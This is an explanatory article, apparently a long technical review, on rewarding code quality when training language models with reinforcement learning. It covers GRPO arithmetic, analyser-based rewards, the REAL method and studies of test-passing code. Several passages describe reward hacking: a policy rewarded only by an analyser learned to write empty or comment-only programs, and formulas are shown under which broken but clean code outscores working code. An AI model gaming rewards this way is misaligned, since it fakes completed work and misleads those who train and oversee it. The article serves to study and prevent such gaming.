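# Rewarding good software design when training AI to write code

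## Why passing tests does not teach good design

Large language models now write a large share of new software, and developers train them to do this mostly by reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, a computer tests them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. The method scales because tests run in seconds and nobody has to grade the programs by hand.

A test compares a program's output with the expected output. Two programs that produce the same output get the same reward, even if one takes a minute to change and the other takes an afternoon. Researchers have tried to address this by also rewarding qualities such as tidy structure, security and ease of change. The way ordinary training calculates rewards explains why these additions are needed and why making them is harder than adding a term to a formula.

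### How a test-based reward trains a model

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Each round of training starts with a task, such as a written request for a function that merges two sorted lists, and tests that the policy does not see. The policy writes several programs for the task, which differ because it picks its words partly by chance. A sandbox runs each program against the tests. A fixed rule turns the result into a number, the reward, which is often 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make programs with higher rewards more likely.

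Training a model to pass tests does make its code correct more often. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, lists thirteen public datasets that pair programming tasks with tests or checking programs. In Code-R1, one project from the survey, training a fairly small model on only 12,000 such problems raised its first-try pass rate on HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks, by 5 to 6%. Much of the work on these datasets goes into making the tests stricter. HardTests, for instance, includes generated corner cases for about 47,000 contest problems to catch more wrong programs. Stricter tests give better evidence that a program is correct, but they still don't check its design.

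*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers on rewards for software work and still recommends using the results of running the code as the main reward wherever tests exist. The difficulty it identifies is that software has competing goals, while training needs a single number.

### What "good code" covers

The usual reference point is ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose 2023 edition divides the quality of a software product into nine characteristics. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, applies four of the nine to source code: functional suitability, maintainability, performance efficiency and security. He leaves out others, such as compatibility and reliability, because a single function or repository rarely allows anyone to measure them. Leaving speed aside,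 and separating out the part of maintainability that spans several files, gives four terms:

- Functional correctness: the program gives the required output for each tested input.
- Maintainability: how easily people or models can understand, change and extend the code later. Kadam looks here at naming, structure, complexity, idiomatic style and documentation.
- Architectural quality: how well the code distributes responsibilities, dependencies and interfaces across files and modules. This is the part of maintainability that one function cannot show.
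- Security: how well the code resists attack. Kadam classifies failures by the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of flaw that attackers exploit.

A very small program is enough to separate correctness from maintainability. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, built 21 small C++ projects with hidden checks on both behaviour and structure. In one of them the model must extend an addition function in three steps, so that it handles more and more types of number. One solution writes the function out again for each type:

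```cpp
int    add(int x, int y)       { return x + y; }
double add(double x, double y) { return x + y; }
// ...and again for every further type
```

The other states the rule once and lets the compiler fill in the type:

```cpp
template <typename Number>
Number add(Number x, Number y) { return x + y; }
```

Both versions pass every test. If the project later needs another type, the first version needs another copy, while the second needs no change. This hardly matters for a one-line function, but when the copied code is a forty-line price calculation, every correction has to be made in every copy, and sooner or later somebody misses one. According to the paper's text, 17 of the 23 model configurations that Zhu and colleagues tried submitted the copied version (the paper's summary table gives 13).

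Across all 21 tasks, 64 of 483 attempts (13%) passed every functional test but failed the structural check. According to the text, three tasks account for 48 of the 64. The models did worst where the structure spans modules. Only 2 of 46 attempts succeeded on the tasks about keeping modules from depending on things they do not need, although the failures include attempts that failed the functional tests or did not compile. This figure comes from just two tasks, so it only suggests where the trouble lies. The structural checks look for particular patterns in the code, so they could reject a sound design that the researchers had not foreseen. The researchers tried to limit this by testing each check against good solutions, shortcuts and near misses.

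### Four programs that all pass

Most of the open models in the 2025 survey learned from tests through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. GRPO has no absolute standard for a good reward. It compares the programs that the policy wrote for the same task and asks how far each one stands above or below its group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a paper on training models to search for information, gives the formula in its common form. For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

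$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean. A positive advantage makes the output more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, in proportion to its size. GRPO also clips the update so that no single step goes too far, and usually adds a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from.

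If all four programs in a group pass their tests, each has a reward of 1 and the mean is 1, so the numerator of each advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementers avoid dividing 0 by 0 by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *MDP-GRPO* (2026) does. The advantage of every program is then exactly zero. Even if one program is elegant and the other three are tangled, copied code, the update is zero apart from the drift penalty.

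Groups in which every attempt passes become more common as the policy improves. If the policy solves a task 90% of the time, eight independent attempts all pass with probability $0.9^8$, or about 43%. At 99%, the probability is about 92%. Test-based training therefore runs out of signal on a task once the programs differ only in design.

Groups in which some programs pass and others fail do not help much either. If three programs pass and one fails, each passing program gets an advantage of 0.58, whether its code is tangled or elegant, and the failing program gets −1.73.

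The obvious remedy is to add a quality score. Suppose an analysis tool or another model rates the four passing programs 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.187.

| Quality score | Advantage from tests alone | Advantage with the quality score added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −1.07 |

The policy now has a reason to prefer the first program. But a cautious designer, knowing that the scorer makes mistakes, would want to give its opinion a small weight. Write the reward as $r_i = t_i + \lambda q_i$, where $t_i$ is 1 for a pass, $q_i$ is the quality score and $\lambda$ is the weight. When every program passes,

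$$A_i = \frac{(1 + \lambda q_i) - (1 + \lambda \bar{q})}{\lambda \sigma_q} = \frac{q_i - \bar{q}}{\sigma_q}$$

with $\bar{q}$ the mean and $\sigma_q$ the standard deviation of the scores. The weight has cancelled. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 gives the same advantages as setting it to 1, apart from the trace left by the small constant in the denominator. If the scorer wrongly gives its 0.9 to the worst of the four programs, that program gets the full 1.60, however little the designer meant to trust the score.

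Dividing by the spread also inflates trivial differences. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 yield advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the four programs are equally good and the differences are noise, the policy still receives a push about as strong as in the earlier case, but in a random direction. Random errors may average out over many groups, but a consistent error, such as overrating programs with long comments, will not.

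The weight keeps quality secondary to correctness when some programs pass the tests and others fail. Suppose the first three programs pass with quality scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the fourth fails and earns nothing, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The advantages are then 0.63, 0.56, 0.54 and −1.73, so passing the tests matters far more than differences in quality. This example includes a gate, a rule that gives the quality part of the reward only to code that passes its tests. Masud and colleagues describe such a design, Posterior-GRPO, in which a preference reward counts only after the code has run successfully. A gate prevents a well-designed but broken program from earning any reward, but it doesn't protect against an unreliable quality score when all the programs pass.

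Some versions of GRPO avoid this problem by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Future-as-Label* (2026), a paper on training models to forecast events, uses one of them. With a weight of 0.1, the four advantages would then be 0.03, 0, −0.01 and −0.02, so the small weight would still limit the design score's influence, as the designer intended. The drawback is that the model also learns proportionally less about design when the scorer is right. With or without the division, much depends on how reliable the score is.

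### How often test-passing code disappoints

Test rewards cannot favour good design among passing programs. Models trained this way might still have learned good design from human-written code earlier in training, so the quality of the code they write has to be measured.

The most direct evidence comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects in which an automated grader tests each proposed fix. METR asked four active maintainers of three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five models as they would any contribution, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which gives an idea of how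 much reviewers vary. METR therefore expressed each model's result as a share of that 68%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, and roughly half of the test-passing patches would not have been merged.

Poor design explains only part of that half. Maintainers who rejected a patch gave as their main reason that it did not solve the problem, that it broke other code, or that its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. As the technology news site The Decoder stressed, many of the rejections came from functional errors. The rejections therefore reflect both weak tests and weak design, but the study does suggest that correctness and code quality can improve separately. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the improvement was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well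 behind Anthropic's models.

METR notes that the models had a single attempt and no feedback, which would not be a fair test of a human contributor, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. According to Kadam, the leading system had reached 97% on the benchmark by September 2026, so the pass rate is now of little use for judging which code is better.

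*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of whole projects, supports the same conclusion, with a complication. It examines how open-source projects changed after adopting Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The study identified 806 adopters by the configuration files that Cursor users leave in a repository, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files. It used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the other projects from the change in the adopters over the same months. This removes the effect of anything that influences all the projects alike.

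Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from SonarQube, a static analyser (a program that inspects code without running it), rose by 30%, and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Both increases lasted. Projects that accumulated more warnings and complexity later added fewer lines.

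A bigger codebase draws more warnings whoever wrote it, and once He and colleagues accounted for the growth in code, the effect on warnings disappeared. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. This is much smaller than the headline figure, but it is better evidence of how the models write. He and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training that favours passing tests over readability. They cannot confirm this from their data, because they observed projects and not training runs. They also acknowledge that the complexity measure was designed for human-written code.

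The gap is wider for security and does not depend on taste. Kadam tested current models on SusVibes, a benchmark built from real repositories, and found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

### Two readings of "unclear intent"

People who complain that a coding model ignores intent can mean two things, and a reward that addresses one will miss the other.

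One complaint is that models act on underspecified requests, which several different programs would satisfy as written, though the user wants only some of them. For example, a user might ask for a script that removes duplicate customers without saying whether a shared email address is enough to make two customers duplicates or the names must match too, or which record to keep. A model that picks an interpretation without telling the user and starts deleting records has acted on unclear intent, even if its code is well written. Tests make this hard to discourage because they encode one interpretation, so a model that guesses correctly gets full marks, while one that stops to ask has produced no program to run.

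The other complaint is about the code. Here the request was clear, but the model wrote a function called `proc2` that multiplies everything by 1.0825 without explaining why. The next developer cannot tell whether the number is a sales tax or a safety margin, or whether it is safe to change. A reviewer can often spot this kind of maintainability failure from the code alone, but would need to see the user's request to spot the guess about duplicate customers.

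## Scoring code by its analyser warnings

A static analyser can find some of the faults that a reviewer would spot without seeing the user's request, such as an unused variable or a password written into the code. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined the findings of several analysers into one number and trained three small models with that number in the reward. They knew of no earlier work that had used quality metrics this way, but there was at least one precedent for a narrower task. *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* describes training Codex, an OpenAI code model, on five static quality metrics to write better unit tests.

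### From warnings to a number

Robeyns and Aitchison's library, codequal_analyzer, runs existing tools and some custom checks over a directory of Python code. It sorts the findings into four categories and takes well under a second per program.

| Category | Examples of what the library flags | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | Overly complex functions, unused code, too many arguments, poor names, missing docstrings (short descriptions inside the code) | Radon, Xenon, Vulture, Pylint |
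| Security | Injection risks (input that an attacker could turn into a command), weak hash functions, hard-coded passwords | Bandit, own checks |
| Performance | Building text piece by piece in a loop, reading files in a loop | Own checks |
| Reliability | Catching every error indiscriminately, loops that never end, missing or inconsistent types | Mypy, own checks |

The categories come from the Consortium for Information and Software Quality (CISQ), an industry body whose measures became the international standard ISO/IEC 5055 in 2021. The standard scores a system by counting its weaknesses. *Measuring the Structural Quality of Software Systems* (Curtis, Martin and Douziech, 2022) reports that experts picked 138 weaknesses they believed developers had to remove to avoid damage to operations or excessive costs.

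The library implements many of these but also counts milder faults. Missing docstrings and poor names, for instance, are not among the 29 maintainability weaknesses that CISQ (2019) lists. A plain count would treat a missing docstring like an injection risk, so the library gives each finding one of five severities, with weights of 0.5 (info), 1 (low), 2.5 (medium), 5 (high) and 10 (critical). If $N_s$ is the number of findings at severity $s$ and $w_s$ is the weight, then

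$$W = \sum_s w_s N_s, \qquad r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1 + W}$$

A program with two low findings and one high finding has a $W$ of 7 and a quality score of 0.125. The total reward is

$$r = 0.2\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{quality}}$$

The format part rewards the policy for putting its answer in a single, complete code block. The correctness part is the share of tests that the program passes.

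The weights are a judgement about relative importance, and Robeyns and Aitchison do not derive them from data. Any fixed scale will be wrong for some programs because, as Curtis and colleagues point out, how severe a weakness is depends on where it is in the system. For example, a weak hash function is dangerous in a login page but harmless in a script that looks for duplicate photos.

### What follows from the formula

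The results in this part come from arithmetic, and Robeyns and Aitchison did not report that their models behaved this way. The table shows how a single analyser finding changes the score of a program that passes every test and has the right format.

| Severity of the one finding | Quality score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Info | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Low | 0.50 | 0.75 |
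| Medium | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| High | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Critical | 0.09 | 0.55 |

One low-severity finding halves the quality score, which lowers the total reward by 0.25. Making that finding critical reduces the reward by only another 0.20, so the penalty rises much less with severity than the weights do.

A program that fails every test but has no findings gets 0.2 for format and 0.5 for quality, for a total of 0.70, while a correct program with one medium finding gets 0.64. A correct program's score falls to 0.70 when $W$ is 1.5, so a correct program with just two low findings scores lower than a wrong one with none.

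GRPO magnifies this small difference. Suppose one program in a group of four is wrong but has no findings, and the other three are correct but have one medium finding each. The wrong program gets an advantage of 1.73 and each correct one gets −0.58. A reward for tests alone would give the same advantages with opposite signs.

A program that does not have to work can easily avoid findings. For example, a function that always returns zero contains almost nothing for an analyser to flag. Setting the quality weight no higher than the correctness weight would keep a fully correct program ahead of one that fails every test. This would do little to weaken the incentive for quality, because the weight cancels in groups where every program passes. But a clean program that failed one test in ten would still beat a fully correct one with a single low-severity finding. Preventing that requires either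 a much smaller weight or a gate that counts quality only when every test passes.

Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) gave analyser warnings a small weight in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*. In their general Python experiment, tests count for 0.7 of the reward and the analyser Ruff for 0.1, with the rest divided between valid syntax and a comparison of how data flows through the program. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a program that passes the tests scores at least 0.7, and one that fails them scores at most 0.3. The share of basic Python problems that their model solved rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. However, they did not report how many Ruff findings the code had before and after training, so the experiment does not show whether a weight of 0.1 is enough to make code tidier.

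The quality score also doesn't adjust for program length. A 10-line program with one low finding scores 0.50, while a 100-line program with ten, the same number per line, scores 0.09. Huang et al. (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, warn that analyser results only make sense in relation to a program's size and completeness. Curtis and colleagues explain that the standard behind the library lets users divide the counts by size to get a defect density. If density were the reward, though, a policy could raise its score by padding the program with harmless lines.

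Robeyns and Aitchison found that the quality-trained models wrote shorter code on average, which they present as a benefit because shorter answers cost less to generate. It may well be a benefit if the models left out only clutter. But the formula also rewards leaving out a necessary check if that check would have triggered a warning, and the average length doesn't show which kind of code was left out. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues name length bias in rewards as one of the problems they still have to solve.

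All these figures use the formula as Robeyns and Aitchison printed it, but in one place they describe the quality reward as an "average score", without specifying what the library averages over. If it scores the four categories separately and averages them, one low finding would remove 0.125 of the quality score instead of half, and most of the reversals above would require more or worse findings.

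### Training on 200 problems

Robeyns and Aitchison could not use the standard benchmarks for small Python tasks. The problems were so self-contained that solutions hardly differed in quality, and few involved passwords, error handling or running other programs. Instead, they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate problems in 25 categories, from removing duplication to handling exceptions. Each problem had a written task, a poor starter program to improve, an ideal solution and tests. They rejected variations on earlier problems and trained on 200 problems.

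One task asks for the total priority of a list of jobs after a series of updates. The starter program records every update in a log file that it never closes, hashes the category names with MD5, an outdated hash function, and searches through a list where a dictionary would find the entry directly. The task requires neither the log nor the hashing. A policy can therefore improve its quality score by deleting faults that the problem generator put in, which is easier than writing a program from scratch without faults.

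Each model had two GRPO training runs, one with the quality reward and one without it as a control. The scores are averages on validation problems not used in training.

| Model | Quality, control | Quality, with quality reward | Correctness, control | Correctness, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
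| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Quality rose in all three models, as expected when training rewards it directly. The effect on correctness matters more, and it varied by model. Qwen's correctness rose by 12 percentage points, Llama's hardly changed, and that of OLMo, the smallest model, fell by almost 9 points, more than a quarter of its original score. OLMo's loss contradicts Robeyns and Aitchison's conclusion that quality improved "without any degradation" in correctness.

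The reward formula would have scored OLMo's change as an improvement. The drop in correctness lowers the reward by $0.3 \times 0.088$, or about 0.026, while the rise in quality raises it by $0.5 \times 0.073$, or about 0.037. A reward with these weights therefore did not push training to correct the drop, but this does not prove that the weights caused it. The paper reports no margins of error for these averages and no repeated runs, so chance could explain part of the drop and part of Qwen's surprisingly large gain.

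The paper also reports a total reward, which rises sharply for all three models. But the paper does not seem to use the same formula for the controls and the quality-trained models, so the separate scores are safer to compare. OLMo's control total, for example, is 0.410, although its correctness and quality scores alone would give 0.487 under the published weights.

To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed human annotators pairs of Qwen programs for the same problem, one from each training run, and asked them to pick the higher-quality one. The order was random, and the annotators did not know which model had written which program. They chose the quality-trained model's program in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

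This is the strongest result in the paper, because analysers often disagree with people. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) compared automatic maintainability scores with human assessments. It found that SonarQube, the analyser used in He and colleagues' study of Cursor, raised many false alarms, while another tool, CodeScene, outperformed the average human expert. The annotators' judgements make it unlikely that Qwen's higher score was only an artefact of the library.

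The reason for the annotators' preference is less clear. Qwen's quality-trained programs also passed more tests, and the annotators were not instructed to ignore correctness. In one published example, the control program is supposed to count how many pairs of numbers in a list are out of order, but it sorts the list first, so the count is always zero. An annotator who noticed would rightly prefer the other program, whatever its style. The annotators also did not have to modify any of the code, which would have tested maintainability more directly. The comparison used only a single answer from the control model, which leaves open whether sampling more programs for the same computing budget would do as well.

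### Tidiness and architecture

The published examples give a good idea of what the policy learned. One program adds up the prices of the items on a shopping list. With shortened names, the loop from the control model is

```python
for item in basket:
    found = False
    if item in prices:
        found = True
        price = prices[item]
        total += price
```

and the quality-trained model wrote

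```python
for item in basket:
    if item in prices:
        total += prices[item]
```

The second version is better because it drops a variable that nothing reads. The model also removed an unused import elsewhere in the program. But both versions silently skip any item without a price. Deciding whether the shop should report an error instead is more important to the design than removing the variable, and a rule about unused code can't determine which behaviour is right.

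Other examples are mixed. For the counting problem, the quality-trained program leaves the list unsorted and no longer builds a long log message, but it computes an MD5 hash of the data that it never uses, and it goes through the list in two almost identical loops where one would do. In another program, the quality-trained model added a type annotation saying that the function returns a whole number, although on large inputs it returns the word "Overflow". The control program had no annotation, which is arguably better, since the next developer may rely on a false one. The library checks for weak hashes and wrong return types, so the reward should have penalised the MD5 hash and the false annotation, but both survived training.

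The best-known metric in the library's maintainability category is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It counts the linearly independent paths through a program. One draws the program as a graph whose nodes are blocks of instructions and whose edges are the possible steps between them. With $E$ edges and $N$ nodes, the complexity of a single function is

$$M = E - N + 2$$

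which usually amounts to the number of decisions plus one. Both shopping loops contain two decisions, the `for` and the `if`, so both have a complexity of 3. The metric does not register the improvement at all, and the reward had to get it from the check for unused code. The two loops in the counting program do leave a trace. Its complexity is 8, and merging them would bring it down to 5. But CISQ's default threshold for a finding is 20, so neither version would violate that rule.

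Cyclomatic complexity measures what happens inside a function, not how functions fit together. The copied addition functions in *Needle in the Repo* each have a complexity of 1, the lowest possible value, no matter how many copies the project contains.

Coupling and cohesion measures come closer to measuring architecture. In *Towards a metrics suite for object oriented design*, Chidamber and Kemerer (1991) introduced the standard set for classes, the units of data and functions that make up an object-oriented program. One measure, coupling between objects, is the number of other classes that a class uses or that use it. When this number is high, a change to one class may require changes to others.

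Lack of cohesion measures whether the functions in a class work on the same data. The 1994 version is the number of pairs of functions that share no data minus the number that share some, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose a class has two functions that work on a customer's address and two that work on invoices. Four of the six possible pairs share no data and two share some, so the score is 2. Splitting the class into an address class and an invoice class gives each a score of zero, and most developers would approve of the split.

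These numbers have some connection to the risk of faults. Basili, Briand and Melo (1995), in *A Validation of Object-Oriented Design Metrics as Quality Indicators*, tested whether they predict which classes are prone to faults, and later work treats that study as a validation. But large classes have more of everything, including faults. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recounts that when later researchers compared classes of similar size, most of the measures no longer predicted faults.

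Researchers disagree about how much other metrics add once code size is accounted for. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) cites work in which size was the only metric that could estimate maintenance to some extent. Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues argue in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (2016) that the correlation between cyclomatic complexity and lines of code is too weak to make complexity redundant. The metrics also overlap. Across 862,517 Java classes, *Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class* (2024) found a correlation of 0.79 between complexity and a measure of how many functions a class can trigger. Adding more metrics to a reward may therefore largely repeat the same preference for small units of code.

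Coupling and cohesion could hardly matter in Robeyns and Aitchison's experiment. Every program they show in the paper is a single function called `solution`, with no classes or modules to connect. Their result is therefore evidence that an analyser reward can make short programs tidier, but it provides almost no evidence about architectural quality.

CISQ's *Software Quality Standards*, the source they worked from, separates practices that a checker can examine in one unit of code, such as the number of arguments, from those that concern the whole system, such as duplicated business logic. CISQ's list of weaknesses includes modules that depend on each other in a circle, functions that call too many outside components, and code that skips a layer of the system to reach a deeper one. The examples of what the library detects include none of these three weaknesses, though the library may detect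 more than the examples show.

Running such checks on larger programs would bring the reward closer to measuring architecture, but someone would have to supply the intended design. One of CISQ's performance rules requires code to access the database only through a dedicated component. If a system has no such component, every database access counts as a weakness, unless the developers tell the analyser that the whole program is allowed direct access. A policy trained on this rule could learn to respect the boundary the developers drew, but it would get no reward for noticing that the boundary was in the wrong place.

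## Combining program analysis with tests

In Robeyns and Aitchison's reward, clean code could outweigh working code. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward that combines one yes-or-no verdict from an analyser with one score from tests. Yao and colleagues presented the method, called REAL, at NeurIPS. They also trained the same models with each half of the reward alone, so readers can see what each half contributes.

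### Following data through a program

Yao and colleagues wrote their own detectors for 18 kinds of security weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration after finding CodeQL, a widely used analyser, "unexpectedly ineffective" on one of their datasets. Most of the detectors use information-flow analysis. They mark where outside data enters the program (sources) and where it could do harm (sinks), then look for a route from a source to a sink on which nothing makes the data safe.

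Their main example is SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles commands into a database query. Suppose a hotel site lets visitors type a price limit:

```python
# Unsafe: the visitor's text becomes part of the command
cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE price < {limit}")

# Safe: the database receives the text separately, as a value
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE price < ?", (limit,))
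```

A visitor who types `0 OR 1=1` into the first version gets every room in the table. To find such flaws, the detector rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once, which makes values easier to trace to their origin. It then follows the possible paths through the program and reports a vulnerability if user input reaches `execute` without protection.

Yao and colleagues preferred to catch more weaknesses even if that meant more false alarms. The detector uses rules of thumb to recognise safe handling, so the policy learns to write code that the detector can recognise as safe. This usually overlaps with code that is safe, but the two can differ.

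REAL checks maintainability with MyPy, a type checker that was also in Robeyns and Aitchison's library. In one example, a function that converts temperatures between scales declares the temperature as text but does arithmetic on it, and doesn't state its return type. MyPy reports both faults. But a type checker can't judge whether a name is informative or a function does too much, so "maintainability" in REAL's results mostly means complete and consistent type annotations.

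### The reward and its results

The quality reward $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The functional reward $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of tests that the program passes. The total is

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

and a program that does not run gets −1. The paper's overview describes the two parts as averaged, which means an $\alpha$ of 0.5. Unlike the $1/(1+W)$ score, this verdict needs no severity weights, but a policy that fixes one of two findings gains nothing for it.

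Yao and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method from which GRPO descends. PPO compares each program with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with a group of programs for the same task. The policies were Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and there were three datasets:

- SecCodePLT+ has security-sensitive tasks, 655 for training and 164 for testing.
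- SafeSQL has database queries that invite SQL injection, 339 for training and 85 for testing. The team wrote seed programs and used GPT-4.1 to generate variations.
- APPS+ has algorithmic problems with MyPy as the detector, 2,038 for training and 519 for testing.

REAL raised the share of the largest model's programs that passed both the tests and the detector from 11% to 62% on SecCodePLT+, from 59% to 86% on SafeSQL, and from 11% to 62% on APPS+. Fine-tuning the same model on good reference solutions reached 46%, 73% and 47%. Asking for maintainable code in the prompt reached only 16% on APPS+. The smallest model was an exception on SecCodePLT+, where fine-tuning reached 46% and REAL reached 40%.

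These gains should be discounted somewhat because the detectors that supplied the reward also graded the results. A policy that had learned what the detectors miss would score as well as one that had learned to write secure code. An independent measure matters because, in Kadam's re-test, training-time techniques beat sampling more programs only on their own analysers' counts. Yao and colleagues also measured security and maintainability in separate scenarios with different tasks, so no program had to be correct, secure and well typed at once, although real software must be.

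The same problem affects their comparison with safety tests, which run the program to try to trigger a weakness. On SecCodePLT+, the largest model reached 62% on the joint measure when trained with the detector and 32% when trained with safety tests. The detector graded both versions, which gave an advantage to the one trained with it. But that version also passed the functional tests more often (76% against 63%), and those tests don't use the detector. On SafeSQL, the functional difference was one task out of 85.

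### Training with half of the reward

In early experiments on another dataset, PurpleLLaMA, Yao and colleagues rewarded the model only for code quality. It learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. An empty program gets full marks because it contains nothing to flag. This is reward hacking, and Kadam's review lists writing such trivial code among the known ways policies exploit a single quality signal.

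They then compared the tests and the detector on their own datasets. Each cell gives the percentages of programs that passed the tests, the detector, and both.

| Model and reward | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL | APPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before training | 13 / 36 / 4 | 41 / 54 / 20 | 20 / 22 / 5 |
| 0.5B, tests only | 73 / 14 / 9 | 78 / 5 / 2 | 25 / 17 / 8 |
| 0.5B, detector only | 7 / 93 / 7 | 35 / 100 / 35 | 4 / 100 / 4 |
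| 0.5B, both | 59 / 80 / 40 | 76 / 89 / 69 | 31 / 96 / 29 |
| 3B, before training | 28 / 34 / 11 | 60 / 46 / 27 | 50 / 14 / 10 |
| 3B, tests only | 77 / 28 / 21 | 86 / 8 / 6 | 56 / 15 / 11 |
| 3B, detector only | 16 / 90 / 12 | 55 / 100 / 55 | 47 / 94 / 44 |
| 3B, both | 74 / 85 / 60 | 85 / 100 / 85 | 55 / 93 / 52 |
| 7B, before training | 30 / 39 / 11 | 65 / 88 / 59 | 59 / 16 / 11 |
| 7B, tests only | 78 / 35 / 29 | 87 / 6 / 4 | 67 / 15 / 12 |
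| 7B, detector only | 34 / 84 / 29 | 64 / 100 / 64 | 56 / 94 / 54 |
| 7B, both | 76 / 83 / 62 | 86 / 100 / 86 | 67 / 92 / 62 |

When only the detector provided the reward, the smallest model nearly collapsed on APPS+. Nearly all its programs were clean, but only 4% passed the tests, down from 20% before training. The paper does not report how many of the programs were trivial. The largest model lost only 3 points on the same tasks and gained 4 on SecCodePLT+, so rewarding quality alone doesn't always lead to empty code. A model that can already solve a problem may be able to add the missing annotations easily while keeping its solution.

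Training on tests alone made the programs much less secure, which is more surprising because a test reward scores working programs the same whether or not they are secure. The share of the largest model's SafeSQL programs that were free of detected flaws fell from 88% to 6%, while the share that passed the tests rose from 65% to 87%. The flaw-free share ended up about as low for the other two model sizes. Yao and colleagues don't explain the drop, but pasting the visitor's text straight into the query may be the shortest way to a correct answer, and nothing in the reward discouraged it.

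Compared with tests alone, the combined reward lowered the largest model's functional correctness by at most about 2 percentage points. The smallest model lost 15 points on SecCodePLT+ but gained 6 on APPS+. The paper gives no margins of error, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

Models also learned the two parts of the reward, security and correctness, at different speeds. In one published example, a query has to accept rooms that meet either of two conditions. The smallest model first wrote an unsafe query that required both conditions. It then wrote a safe query that still required both, and got the logic right only at the end. Security was easier to learn because the same fix works on almost every task, while each task has its own logic.

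### Adding and gating

REAL adds a program analysis score to a test score. With equal weights, a program that fails every test but has no analysis findings gets 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test but has one finding.

A gated reward multiplies by correctness instead of adding it. Let $c$ be 1 if a program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be its quality score. If the program earns the full format reward, Robeyns and Aitchison's reward is $0.2 + 0.3c + 0.5q$. A gated version with the same maximum is $c(0.5 + 0.5q)$.

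| Program | $c$ | $q$ | Additive reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but clean | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Correct, one medium finding | 1 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Correct and clean | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two formulas give the same score for any correct program, since both reduce to $0.5 + 0.5q$ when $c$ is 1. The gate changes only the scores of failing programs, and this puts the wrong program back below the correct one.

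This works only if $c$ is all or nothing. If $c$ gives partial credit for tests, a program that fails a few tests but has no analysis findings can still score higher than a correct program with a finding.

The gate gives little signal about quality when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose the policy solves a task 5% of the time and writes eight programs. With probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%, all eight fail and get zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. In another 28% of groups, exactly one program passes, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it the same advantage of 2.65 whatever its quality. Only about 6% of groups contain at least two passing programs whose quality GRPO can compare. An additive reward would give some signal about tidiness in nearly every group, though mostly from programs that don't work.

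### Evidence from training for speed

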